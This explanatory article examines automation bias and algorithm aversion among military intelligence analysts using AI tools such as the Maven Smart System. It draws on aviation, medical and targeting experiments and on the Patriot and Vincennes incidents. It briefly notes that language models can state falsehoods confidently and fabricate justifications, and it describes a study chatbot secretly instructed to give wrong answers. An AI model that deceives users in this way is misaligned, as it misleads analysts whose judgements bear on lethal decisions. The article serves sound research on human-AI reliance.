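# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI in military intelligence analysis

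## How AI supports military intelligence, and what automation bias is

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers first studied it in aviation and medicine, where pilots and doctors had long worked with automated aids. Armed forces now face it too, because AI software sorts sensor data for their intelligence analysts, proposes identifications and targets, and drafts text for reports. A strike can hit the wrong people if an analyst accepts a wrong identification without checking it, and a real threat can go unreported if the analyst rejects a correct one.

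### From a question to a decision

Military intelligence starts with something a commander needs to know and aims to provide an answer in time to act on it. UK and US doctrine divide this work slightly differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* has four steps: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. US doctrine, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarises, lists analysis and production separately and adds evaluation and feedback.

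In a hypothetical case, a commander wants to know whether an enemy brigade has moved mobile missile launchers into a stretch of forest. Staff turn the question into a formal requirement, rank it against others and assign a satellite to it. This is tasking, the core of what British doctrine calls direction. During collection, the satellite photographs the forest, while other units intercept radio traffic or talk to human sources. Processing makes the raw material usable, for example by translating the intercepts and marking objects in the images. In analysis, an imagery analyst judges whether the long vehicles under the trees are launchers, and a colleague compares that judgement with the intercepts and earlier reports. The commander receives the resulting report and decides whether to watch, move or strike.

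In practice the steps overlap and repeat, and a strike raises new questions about what it hit. The Congressional Research Service also notes that US joint doctrine requires intelligence staff to confirm earlier analysis by several methods, to guard against enemy deception. This bears directly on automation bias, because an analyst who lets software replace cross-checking skips a required step.

### Where AI enters

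An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and gives a human an identification, ranking or recommendation to accept or reject. Militaries have used simpler computerised aids for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input, so a sceptical officer can redo the calculation. AI systems instead extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and the path from input to output is often hard to follow, so an officer who doubts the result usually has to go back to the evidence. Nadibaidze and colleagues also caution that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, which needs to be shown.

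Object detection is used at the processing step. A model trained on labelled images draws a box around each object it classes as a launcher, ship or aircraft. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven models speed up the search for objects and direct analysts to abnormal activity in near real time. The software therefore influences where analysts look as well as what they conclude. Some products involve no analyst, so the recipient is the first person able to question them. The trade outlet Breaking Defense reported that the agency labels AI-made geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) "machine-generated GEOINT", and quoted the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as saying that "no human hands" take part in that template or its dissemination.

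Fusion software combines feeds from different sensors and sources, so that a radar track, an intercepted call and a box on an image appear as one object on a map. This saves an analyst hours of matching by hand. But the match is now machine output, and someone has to decide whether to accept that all three traces belong to the same vehicle.

Scoring systems make inferences that are further removed from what a sensor can show. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe machine-learning tools that use a person's contacts with others in a network to predict whether that person has links to a terrorist organisation, or how senior they are. Analysts may be able to confirm that a vehicle is a launcher with a second photograph, but they may have no comparable way to check whether someone belongs to an armed group, which is an inference about the person's role and conduct. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown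 University, warns that data on human behaviour are particularly hard to use well because much of it is not directly observable.

The newest tools are large language models, AI models that generate text, which intelligence staff use to query, summarise and draft. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA tool that summarises open-source material, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a model named ChatDIA on a top-secret network. According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, the agency is now adapting ChatDIA to work with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The CIA plans AI "coworkers" for drafting and editing, though its deputy director insists that they will not do the analysts' thinking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts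 sift vast data troves*, reports that the cybersecurity chief at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster" with AI. CSET notes that language models can present false information with confidence and fabricate justifications for it. The need to check their output is less obvious than with a box drawn on an image, because a fluent paragraph with reasons attached can look like work that a colleague has already checked.

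### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's data-fusion and targeting platform, now combines many of these functions. It is built by the software company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme that began in 2017. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley: Pentagon Finding More Uses for Maven* describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes without changing systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. Analysts who might once have noticed that two systems disagreed may now see only one picture.

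Use of Maven has grown quickly. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Whitworth counted 20,000 active users of NGA Maven in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a Pentagon official, the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The official tied the rise to the war with Iran, in which US forces used the platform for targeting. The earlier count may not cover the same set of tools as the later two, and none of the counts measures how closely people check what they see.

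Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. That is about 60 pages for each of its 100,000 users, so people can read only part of this material closely. The article describes an October 2026 licence that opens the platform to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application.

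NATO has its own version of Maven, which can run models from Meta and the French company Mistral. It reached full technical operational capability in June 2026 and is cleared for the alliance's classified network, according to NATO (2026). However, Germany and France have not brought Maven into their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report that draws on Reuters.

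### Bias, aversion and appropriate reliance

The usual academic definition of automation bias comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) add that the shortcut becomes a bias when the person monitors less than the technology's accuracy or the task's importance warrants.

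Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. In the forest case, the analyst would make this error if she reported a timber lorry as a launcher because the software had boxed it. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. She would make this error if she scrolled past a real launcher under netting because there was no box.

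Automated aids can cause omission errors that are easy to mistake for ordinary inattention. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on the same tasks and events with and without an automated aid. The aid modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, but people using it also made omission errors that people without it did not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found a similar pattern among 120 medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulation. In the simplest scenarios, correct alerts cut undetected prescribing errors by 38.3 per cent compared with working without software, while faulty software raised them by 33.3 per cent. Neither study involved intelligence work, but both show that the same tool can prevent or cause errors, depending on whether it is right.

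Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, is the rejection of automated advice that is better than one's own judgement or the available alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to describe forecasters who often preferred a human to a statistical algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are not two ends of one scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin observe that a person cannot over-trust a system and be averse to it at the same time, but can be free of both.

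Between the two failings lies appropriate reliance, or calibrated trust: accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. With the forest analyst's work as the example, the possibilities are these:

| | Analyst follows the advice | Analyst rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance: a real launcher goes into the report | Under-reliance: the analyst deletes a real launcher; a habit of doing so with a good system is algorithm aversion |
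| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: a timber lorry goes into the report as a launcher (commission error), or the analyst takes the absence of a box to mean an empty clearing (omission error) | Appropriate reliance: the analyst recognises the lorry, or finds the launcher that the software missed |

### Why accuracy is the yardstick

The rate at which analysts agree with the software is, by itself, a nearly useless measure of automation bias. Suppose the software flags 100 vehicles as launchers, of which 90 are launchers and 10 are lorries. Its positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 per cent. One analyst accepts every flag and is right 90 times. A second thinks she ought to challenge the software and rejects ten flags, but she cannot tell which are wrong. On average she rejects nine launchers and one lorry, so she is right 82 times. A third rejects only the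 ten lorries and is right every time. The second and third analysts agree with the software equally often, and the first, who agrees with it most, is more accurate than the second.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) makes the point with a weaker system. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which cases they override.

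The analyst's score of 90 correct answers out of 100 does not show whether she was biased in accepting every flag. If the images do not show enough detail to tell a lorry from a launcher, and she has no other source, accepting a system that is right nine times in ten is the best she can do. But if she could have opened a second image of each site with one click, and stopped doing so because the software is usually right, she showed automation bias, because she let the software replace a search that the task required. Her score does not show skill either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly, and treats wholesale acceptance of an accurate system as mere compliance.

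Researchers also differ over what to compare the AI's advice with. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* compares it with the correct answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares it with the answer the person would have reached alone, so over-reliance means trusting the AI when the person would have judged better. This matters in practice because an analyst who would have mistaken a lorry for a launcher without the AI has not deferred to it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when the person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. It counts a switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice as a success. This measure suits a laboratory, but few working analysts record a first answer before they see the AI's advice.

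How heavily analysts should rely on a model depends on its accuracy where and when they use it. NGA claims that its models meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. Where that holds, heavy reliance on them is reasonable. But CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A model trained to recognize launchers in open desert may do much worse when they are under snow-covered pines. Analysts who are used to trusting the model may then keep doing so even though its performance has dropped.

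### Errors of the machine, the data and the person

A wrong report or strike can result from a fault in the model, the data or the analyst's work, so it does not by itself show automation bias. The model may mistake a timber lorry for a launcher. The data can be misleading even when the model works correctly, for example if the image of a launcher is dated last month or shows a convincing enemy decoy. The analyst may fail to open a second image or read the date. Only the analyst's failure can be automation bias, and only if she had the time and means to check but did not because of the software's output.

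Real cases usually mix these problems, and each needs a different fix. Retraining the model does not update old imagery, and a course on cognitive bias does not help an analyst whose screen never showed the imagery's date. The distinction also shows the limits of keeping a human in the loop, which means requiring a person to approve an action before it is taken. That person can catch the machine's error only if they have and use evidence other than its output.

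### Three views of the problem

Writers on AI in military intelligence disagree about which failure is most worrying. Some worry that people defer to the machine too readily, and that speed and volume will turn analysts into passive recipients of its output. Others worry that people distrust the machine too much, especially after seeing it err, and so reject good advice. A third group focuses on the organisation, which sets the training, the procedures and the time for checking. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) trace the bias to users, technical design and organisations. To illustrate the role of organisations, they compare how two US services run similar missile-defence systems. The Army tends to rely on the system when using Patriot, while the Navy tends to rely on the human when using AEGIS.

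## The view that people defer to the machine too readily

Some researchers argue that human review of AI output tends to become a formality, because reviewers gradually stop forming their own judgement even though they may reject the output and they sign the decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, writes that a human in the loop gives a "false sense of security", because placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. According to Gupta (2026), in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that AI output may inform a decision on whether a target is lawful. But it warns that a person who lets the output replace her judgement risks becoming a "human rubber stamp".

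This view allows that deferring to a machine is sometimes correct. Kahn gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A catapult launch is a narrow task that repeats under known conditions. An analyst searching a new stretch of forest for missile launchers has no assurance that her software will work as reliably there. The argument is about how her checking changes when the software is usually right but sometimes wrong.

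### Why checking lapses

Checking takes effort, and people try to save effort. Psychologists call this the cognitive miser hypothesis, and Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who did much of the early work on automation bias, based their explanation on it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call that explanation the cognitive-heuristic account. On this account, an analyst may defer to the software without believing that it is cleverer than she is. A box marked "launcher" gives her an answer with no effort, while opening a second image takes several minutes and will usually give the same answer.

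People also defer because they think the machine knows better. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the overtrust account, and note that people may credit a system with superior ability because of its reputation alone. In an extreme case, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who trusted its figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. The system did not use AI, but Kahn and colleagues count the case as automation bias.

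The two accounts describe different failures. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a person follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence within reach, and strong when she knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A reminder to open the second image may help an analyst with the weak form, but it does little for one who has opened it, seen a timber lorry, and decided that the software must have detected something she missed. People can also look directly at contradictory information without taking it in, and a log of opened images would still record a completed check.

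Skitka's research suggests when each account applies. In early studies, which put all the relevant data in plain view, people's belief that computers are superior strongly predicted whether they obeyed a computer that the data contradicted. When the information took more work to obtain, attention and effort mattered far more than such beliefs. Much intelligence analysis resembles the second situation, since the contradicting evidence may be in another database or require a new satellite pass.

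A heavy workload worsens automation bias by dividing attention. Someone watching several feeds will attend to the ones that need action and leave the automated one unchecked. But giving analysts fewer feeds would not remove the problem, because automation bias also occurs in single-task work. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues summarise, found it in tasks such as reading scans for cancer and interpreting computerised heart traces. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had long attributed it mainly to multitasking.

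Trust also grows as a system builds a good record. Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. He wrote that he became so comfortable with it that he missed exits while busy with emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who had first used a more capable system also trusted other systems that might be less capable. Something similar could happen on a platform such as Maven, which puts many models behind one interface. An analyst who has learned to trust its ship detection may also trust a model whose accuracy she has never seen tested.

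The record can also mislead, because an analyst counts undiscovered errors as successes. A driver who misses an exit finds out within minutes, but an analyst may never learn that a "launcher" she reported was a lorry.

The last mechanism is the effort of verification, which is greater for omissions than for false alarms. An analyst can check a flag by looking at the box, but to check that the software has missed nothing, she has to search the entire image, which is the work it was supposed to save her. She therefore cannot save all of that time and still be fully protected against omissions.

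### Why a more accurate system can let more errors through

The number of machine errors that reach a report is the number of outputs multiplied by the share that are wrong and the share of wrong ones that the reviewer misses. Better software makes fewer errors, but if it also makes the reviewer less watchful, a larger share of those errors will get through.

Suppose a program makes 1,000 identifications and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. A wary analyst catches 90 of the 100 errors, so 10 get through. An improved version gets only 2 per cent wrong, but by now the analyst trusts it and catches just 6 of the 20 errors, so 14 get through. The error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the share of errors she misses has risen sevenfold, from 10 to 70 per cent. More errors get through whenever the share she misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. If she had caught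 12 of the 20, only 8 would have got through, fewer than with the original program.

The arithmetic also shows why her vigilance would fade. If each check takes three minutes, she finds an error on average about every half hour with the first version and every two and a half hours with the second. Most of her work now seems wasted, and any harm from an error she misses falls on the people at the wrongly identified site. A commander who is pleased with the new version may also run it over far more imagery, which increases the first quantity and leaves less time for each check.

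### The flight-simulator experiments

The first evidence came from aviation. In 1992 Mosier and her colleagues put pilots in a simulated engine fire and gave some of them an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the healthy engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of these pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Even with a traditional checklist, 25 per cent of pilots made the same mistake.

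Mosier, Skitka and colleagues followed this in 1998 with a study of pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays. They expected pilots to check more carefully if they had to answer for their performance, but making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors. That result came from a later analysis of the data, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

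When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots in the 1998 study how they had reached their decisions, some "remembered" indications that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. People investigating automation bias should therefore consider that an analyst who says after a bad strike that she saw confirming evidence may be sincerely misremembering.

The clearest measurement comes from Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*. Eighty students worked through eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. There were 100 such events, and half the students had an aid that announced them and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.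 The experimenters had told the students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six, and only one person obeyed none. The students could have avoided every one of these mistakes by looking at another part of the same screen.

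Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12, so their mistakes were concentrated where the aid was wrong. This trade-off may be good for a pilot facing random faults, but it is worse for an intelligence analyst, because an adversary is trying to find out what makes the machine fail and can then cause more of those failures.

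The students' own estimates complicate the view that they trusted the aid too much. They put its reliability at only about 81 or 82 per cent, when it was right 94 per cent of the time. They still followed it when it was wrong, which suggests that saved effort and divided attention contributed more to their errors than excessive trust did.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation failed to report (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). If two analysts look at the same display and both wait for it to alert them, the second analyst adds little. The researchers also found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This fits the difference in the effort that checking takes, since a trained person can look harder at a flag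 but has nothing to look at when no flag appears.

In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research, treating automation bias and lax monitoring as related responses to overtrust. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey found the bias tends to be stronger when the aid recommends an action than when it only supports the user's analysis, and when users get no case-by-case feedback on confidence. Workload, time pressure and the way a team divides responsibility also affect it. By this reasoning, software that nominates a target for approval is riskier than software that lays out the sensor data for an analyst to interpret.

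Medical studies extend the finding to work more like imagery analysis, since radiologists also search complex images for small signs. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had qualified radiologists do part of their normal job, reading mammograms, with the help of a decision-support system. The system's wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of experience, though less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow them.

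### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested deference to a robot in simulated decisions about lethal force. The researchers first showed participants images of children and of the destruction from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings in about five seconds, each with a symbol marking the people there as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it actually processed no images and disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was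 right.

The researchers ran the test with 135 students and then with 423 adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and the online group in 67.3 per cent. When it agreed, almost nobody changed. The students had identified 72.1 per cent of the targets correctly at first, but in the rounds where the robot disagreed their final accuracy was 53.8 per cent. The online group's accuracy likewise fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Both groups were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they still cared about the result.

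Confidence and perceived competence explain much of this. Students who stood by their answer had initially rated their confidence in it at about 66 out of 100, while those who gave way had rated theirs at about 49. Participants in the online group rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. The more intelligent they thought the robot was, the more readily they gave way.

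It is hard to call this automation bias, however, because participants had no evidence left to check once the symbol had gone. They had only a shaky memory and the robot's opinion, and a person who believes that her partner is right more often than she is does well to switch when they disagree. The participants were wrong to believe that the robot was good at the task, but the researchers gave them no results that would have shown them otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues therefore show how quickly people credit an unfamiliar machine with competence, but do not show that people would ignore a second image if they had one. The researchers also state that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats.

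### When the machine gives reasons

Language models give reasons with their answers, and the best-known recent evidence on how people respond comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School on cognitive surrender, their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

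In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They opened it on about half the puzzles, and when they did and it was wrong, they adopted its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Across all three experiments, people adopted the wrong answer 73.2 per cent of the time, which is the source of the claim that people follow a wrong assistant three times in four.

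That figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. It leaves out the puzzles on which they chose not to ask it. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one that people tend to give anyway, and participants without any help got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent measures the harm better, because the participants who had the chatbot and the puzzles it got wrong were both chosen at random.

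In the study's second experiment, which tested a 30-second limit, people followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time with the limit and 74.6 per cent without it. Gupta, applying the study to war, writes that the limit roughly tripled the odds that people would surrender to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. But that estimate comes from an analysis of all three experiments that compares following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then solving the puzzle. Under the limit, these successful rejections fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2 per cent. Cases in which people rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one rose by about eight points, so following rose by only about four. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

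So the deadline was harmful mainly because it left people too little time to work out a better answer. An analyst short of time might doubt a summary but have no alternative.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the comparison group, but they still accepted it more often than not. Intelligence analysts rarely find out so quickly whether they were right.

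Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77.0 per cent with the chatbot and 65.3 per cent without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall reliably among people who had received more wrong answers. If the same thing happens to analysts, a commander will be less able to use their stated confidence to gauge whether a judgement is true.

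It is less clear how much of this comes from fluent, confident wording. Shaw and Nave think such wording encourages surrender, but they did not vary it, and every wrong answer was given with the same confidence. Holbrook and colleagues offer an indirect comparison. People reversed their identifications in 68.9 per cent of cases when a machine disagreed in lively speech, and in 65.1 per cent when a similar machine disagreed through a text box. The difference was under four percentage points, and people reversed their identifications in most cases either way.

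Prose may do more harm by making verification harder. An analyst checking a box on an image has one claim about one place to verify. To check a paragraph that summarises forty intercepts, she has to trace many claims to their sources and reread the intercepts to find what was left out. The explanation that comes with the summary is not an independent check, because the same model produced both.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

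The military case that researchers cite most often in this debate involves Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that predates modern AI. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it treats as threats. An operator can identify each radar track or let the computer do it. The evidence includes the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and its reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer. In semi-automatic mode, the computer then ranks the threats and a person orders each launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it.

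Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, which were then shot down, killing three aircrew. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, it found that the shootings resulted from a series of failures, "some human and some machine". The board criticised the system's displays, software, protocols and operating philosophy as poorly suited to the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and made it the default in its 2002 guidance, noting that operators facing a ballistic missile have very little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted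 of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a strong reputation from the 1991 Gulf War.

Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and did so on a wrongly identified track. This is the most important detail for the argument about human review. Kahn and colleagues quote a later researcher who concluded that such a system in the hands of inadequately trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system". Jovchevski and colleagues add that operators complied with the computer's classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. If so, this was the strong form of the bias, in which people see the warning signs and defer anyway.

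The shootings show that requiring human confirmation can fail to stop a machine's error, but they are weaker evidence of what the operators were thinking. The operators had been drilled to trust the system and engage early, and had little time to do anything else. They may have been following their training rather than using the computer as a mental shortcut. Because it is unclear how much of their deference was their own and how much was taught by doctrine, those who blame organisations also cite the case.

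### Who took part in the experiments

Most of the people in these experiments were not military analysts. Skitka's NASA comparison used students, as did Holbrook's first experiment, and Shaw and Nave recruited through a university laboratory and an online platform. Holbrook and colleagues call for tests on people with relevant expertise, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. The studies of pilots and radiologists best answer this objection, because their participants were professionals and still followed bad advice. But a pilot deals with a fire in minutes, and a radiologist does not usually expect deliberately falsified evidence. An intelligence analyst may have hours or days and several kinds of source, and is trained to suspect deception.

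Experiments on students could overstate or understate how readily analysts defer to the machine. Training and the habit of cross-checking could make analysts more resistant than students. But the experimenters planted far more errors than a good system would make, on 12 of 100 events in Skitka's comparison and on about half the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's. Users of a military system that failed so often would soon learn to doubt it. An analyst whose software has been right for months has had much longer to lose the habit of checking than any student in a one-hour session. Tests on soldiers and cadets come closer to an analyst's situation, though they too last hours rather than months.

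## The view that people distrust the machine too much

Much legal and ethical writing about military AI assumes that officers will approve whatever the software recommends. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that the evidence does not yet justify this fear. He writes that scholars repeat the claim so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. They also tend to overlook algorithm aversion, even though research suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. In his own experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

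A political declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries have endorsed asks states to train their personnel against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues think aversion to AI can do as much damage as over-reliance, and they suggest two reasons why over-reliance gets more attention. AI errors tend to look plausible, so people worry about accepting them. People also blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same.

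Shereshevsky's complaint is fair when applied to targeting, because researchers have seldom tested the people who approve strikes. But pilots and radiologists have followed bad advice in experiments, so the fear he criticises has some basis.

### What the original experiments found

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any mechanical forecasting procedure, including simple statistical rules. In their five studies, participants watched forecasts being made by an algorithm, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. Those who had watched the algorithm were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

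By this account, an analyst who catches the software labelling a timber lorry as a launcher may stop using it, even if it is right more often than she is. One mistake is weak evidence about the reliability of a program that makes thousands of identifications. But an odd enough mistake can reveal a general weakness, such as labelling anything long and parked under trees as a launcher. She would then have good reason to doubt the program in forests but not elsewhere.

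This kind of aversion depends on seeing the machine make an error. Because many errors go unnoticed, the same error rate can produce distrust in one unit and complacency in another.

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer it. In the six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people making numerical estimates and forecasts followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The exception was professionals who forecast regularly, in this case people working in US national security. They gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. They also discounted advice from other people, so experts' apparent distrust of machines may be confidence in their own judgment.

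Other results suggest that aversion is far from universal. In an online experiment reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants judged answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour the human ones. Antoniou separates two possible causes of aversion: a belief that the algorithm is less able, and a dislike of choosing an algorithm at all. Test results might change the mind of an officer who doubts a system's ability, but they would do little to persuade one who simply does not want a machine involved.

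People's trust in AI also depends on how familiar they are with it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or an algorithm. Respondents with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more experience tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. An armed force that gives everyone a short introduction to AI could therefore replace some aversion with over-reliance.

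### Why officers and analysts might resist more than others

An officer who approves a strike may have to explain it to superiors or a court. It is easier to say that she judged the evidence herself than that the system ranked the target highly, particularly if she cannot say how it arrived at the ranking. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) lists the wish for agency and control as one cause of aversion. The difference in blame that Kahn and colleagues describe gives her another reason to reject the system's recommendations. Investigators will try to identify who approved a wrong recommendation that killed people, but perhaps nobody will find out that she rejected a correct one and left a launcher in place.

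Professional pride leads people to distrust machines by making them more confident in themselves. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which highly confident people unfairly rejected input from automated systems, while people with little confidence in themselves relied on the systems more. An imagery analyst with fifteen years' practice has earned some of her confidence, but it becomes a problem on a task that the software now does better than she does, because she can't tell from her past successes that it has overtaken her.

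Each of these pressures can also have the opposite effect. An officer who fears blame may welcome a machine because she can blame it for mistakes. Military training might also reduce aversion by accustoming people to decision aids, which is why Kahn and colleagues predicted that West Point cadets would show less aversion than the public.

Reluctance to act on software's advice can also reflect a higher standard of proof rather than aversion. An officer may demand a second source before any strike, whether a person or software proposed it, because a mistake would be grave. She is averse to the software only if she holds it to a stricter standard than a colleague who is no more accurate.

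### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In 2024 Kahn and colleagues wrote that the ship's AEGIS system had identified the aircraft as a civilian plane climbing after take-off, and that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. In 2026 Kahn and different co-authors made the stronger claim that the crew "rejected" a correct identification. The idea that the machine worked and the crew failed goes back to the first leaks from the official inquiry, which Time reported in 1988 in *Blaming Men, Not Machines*.

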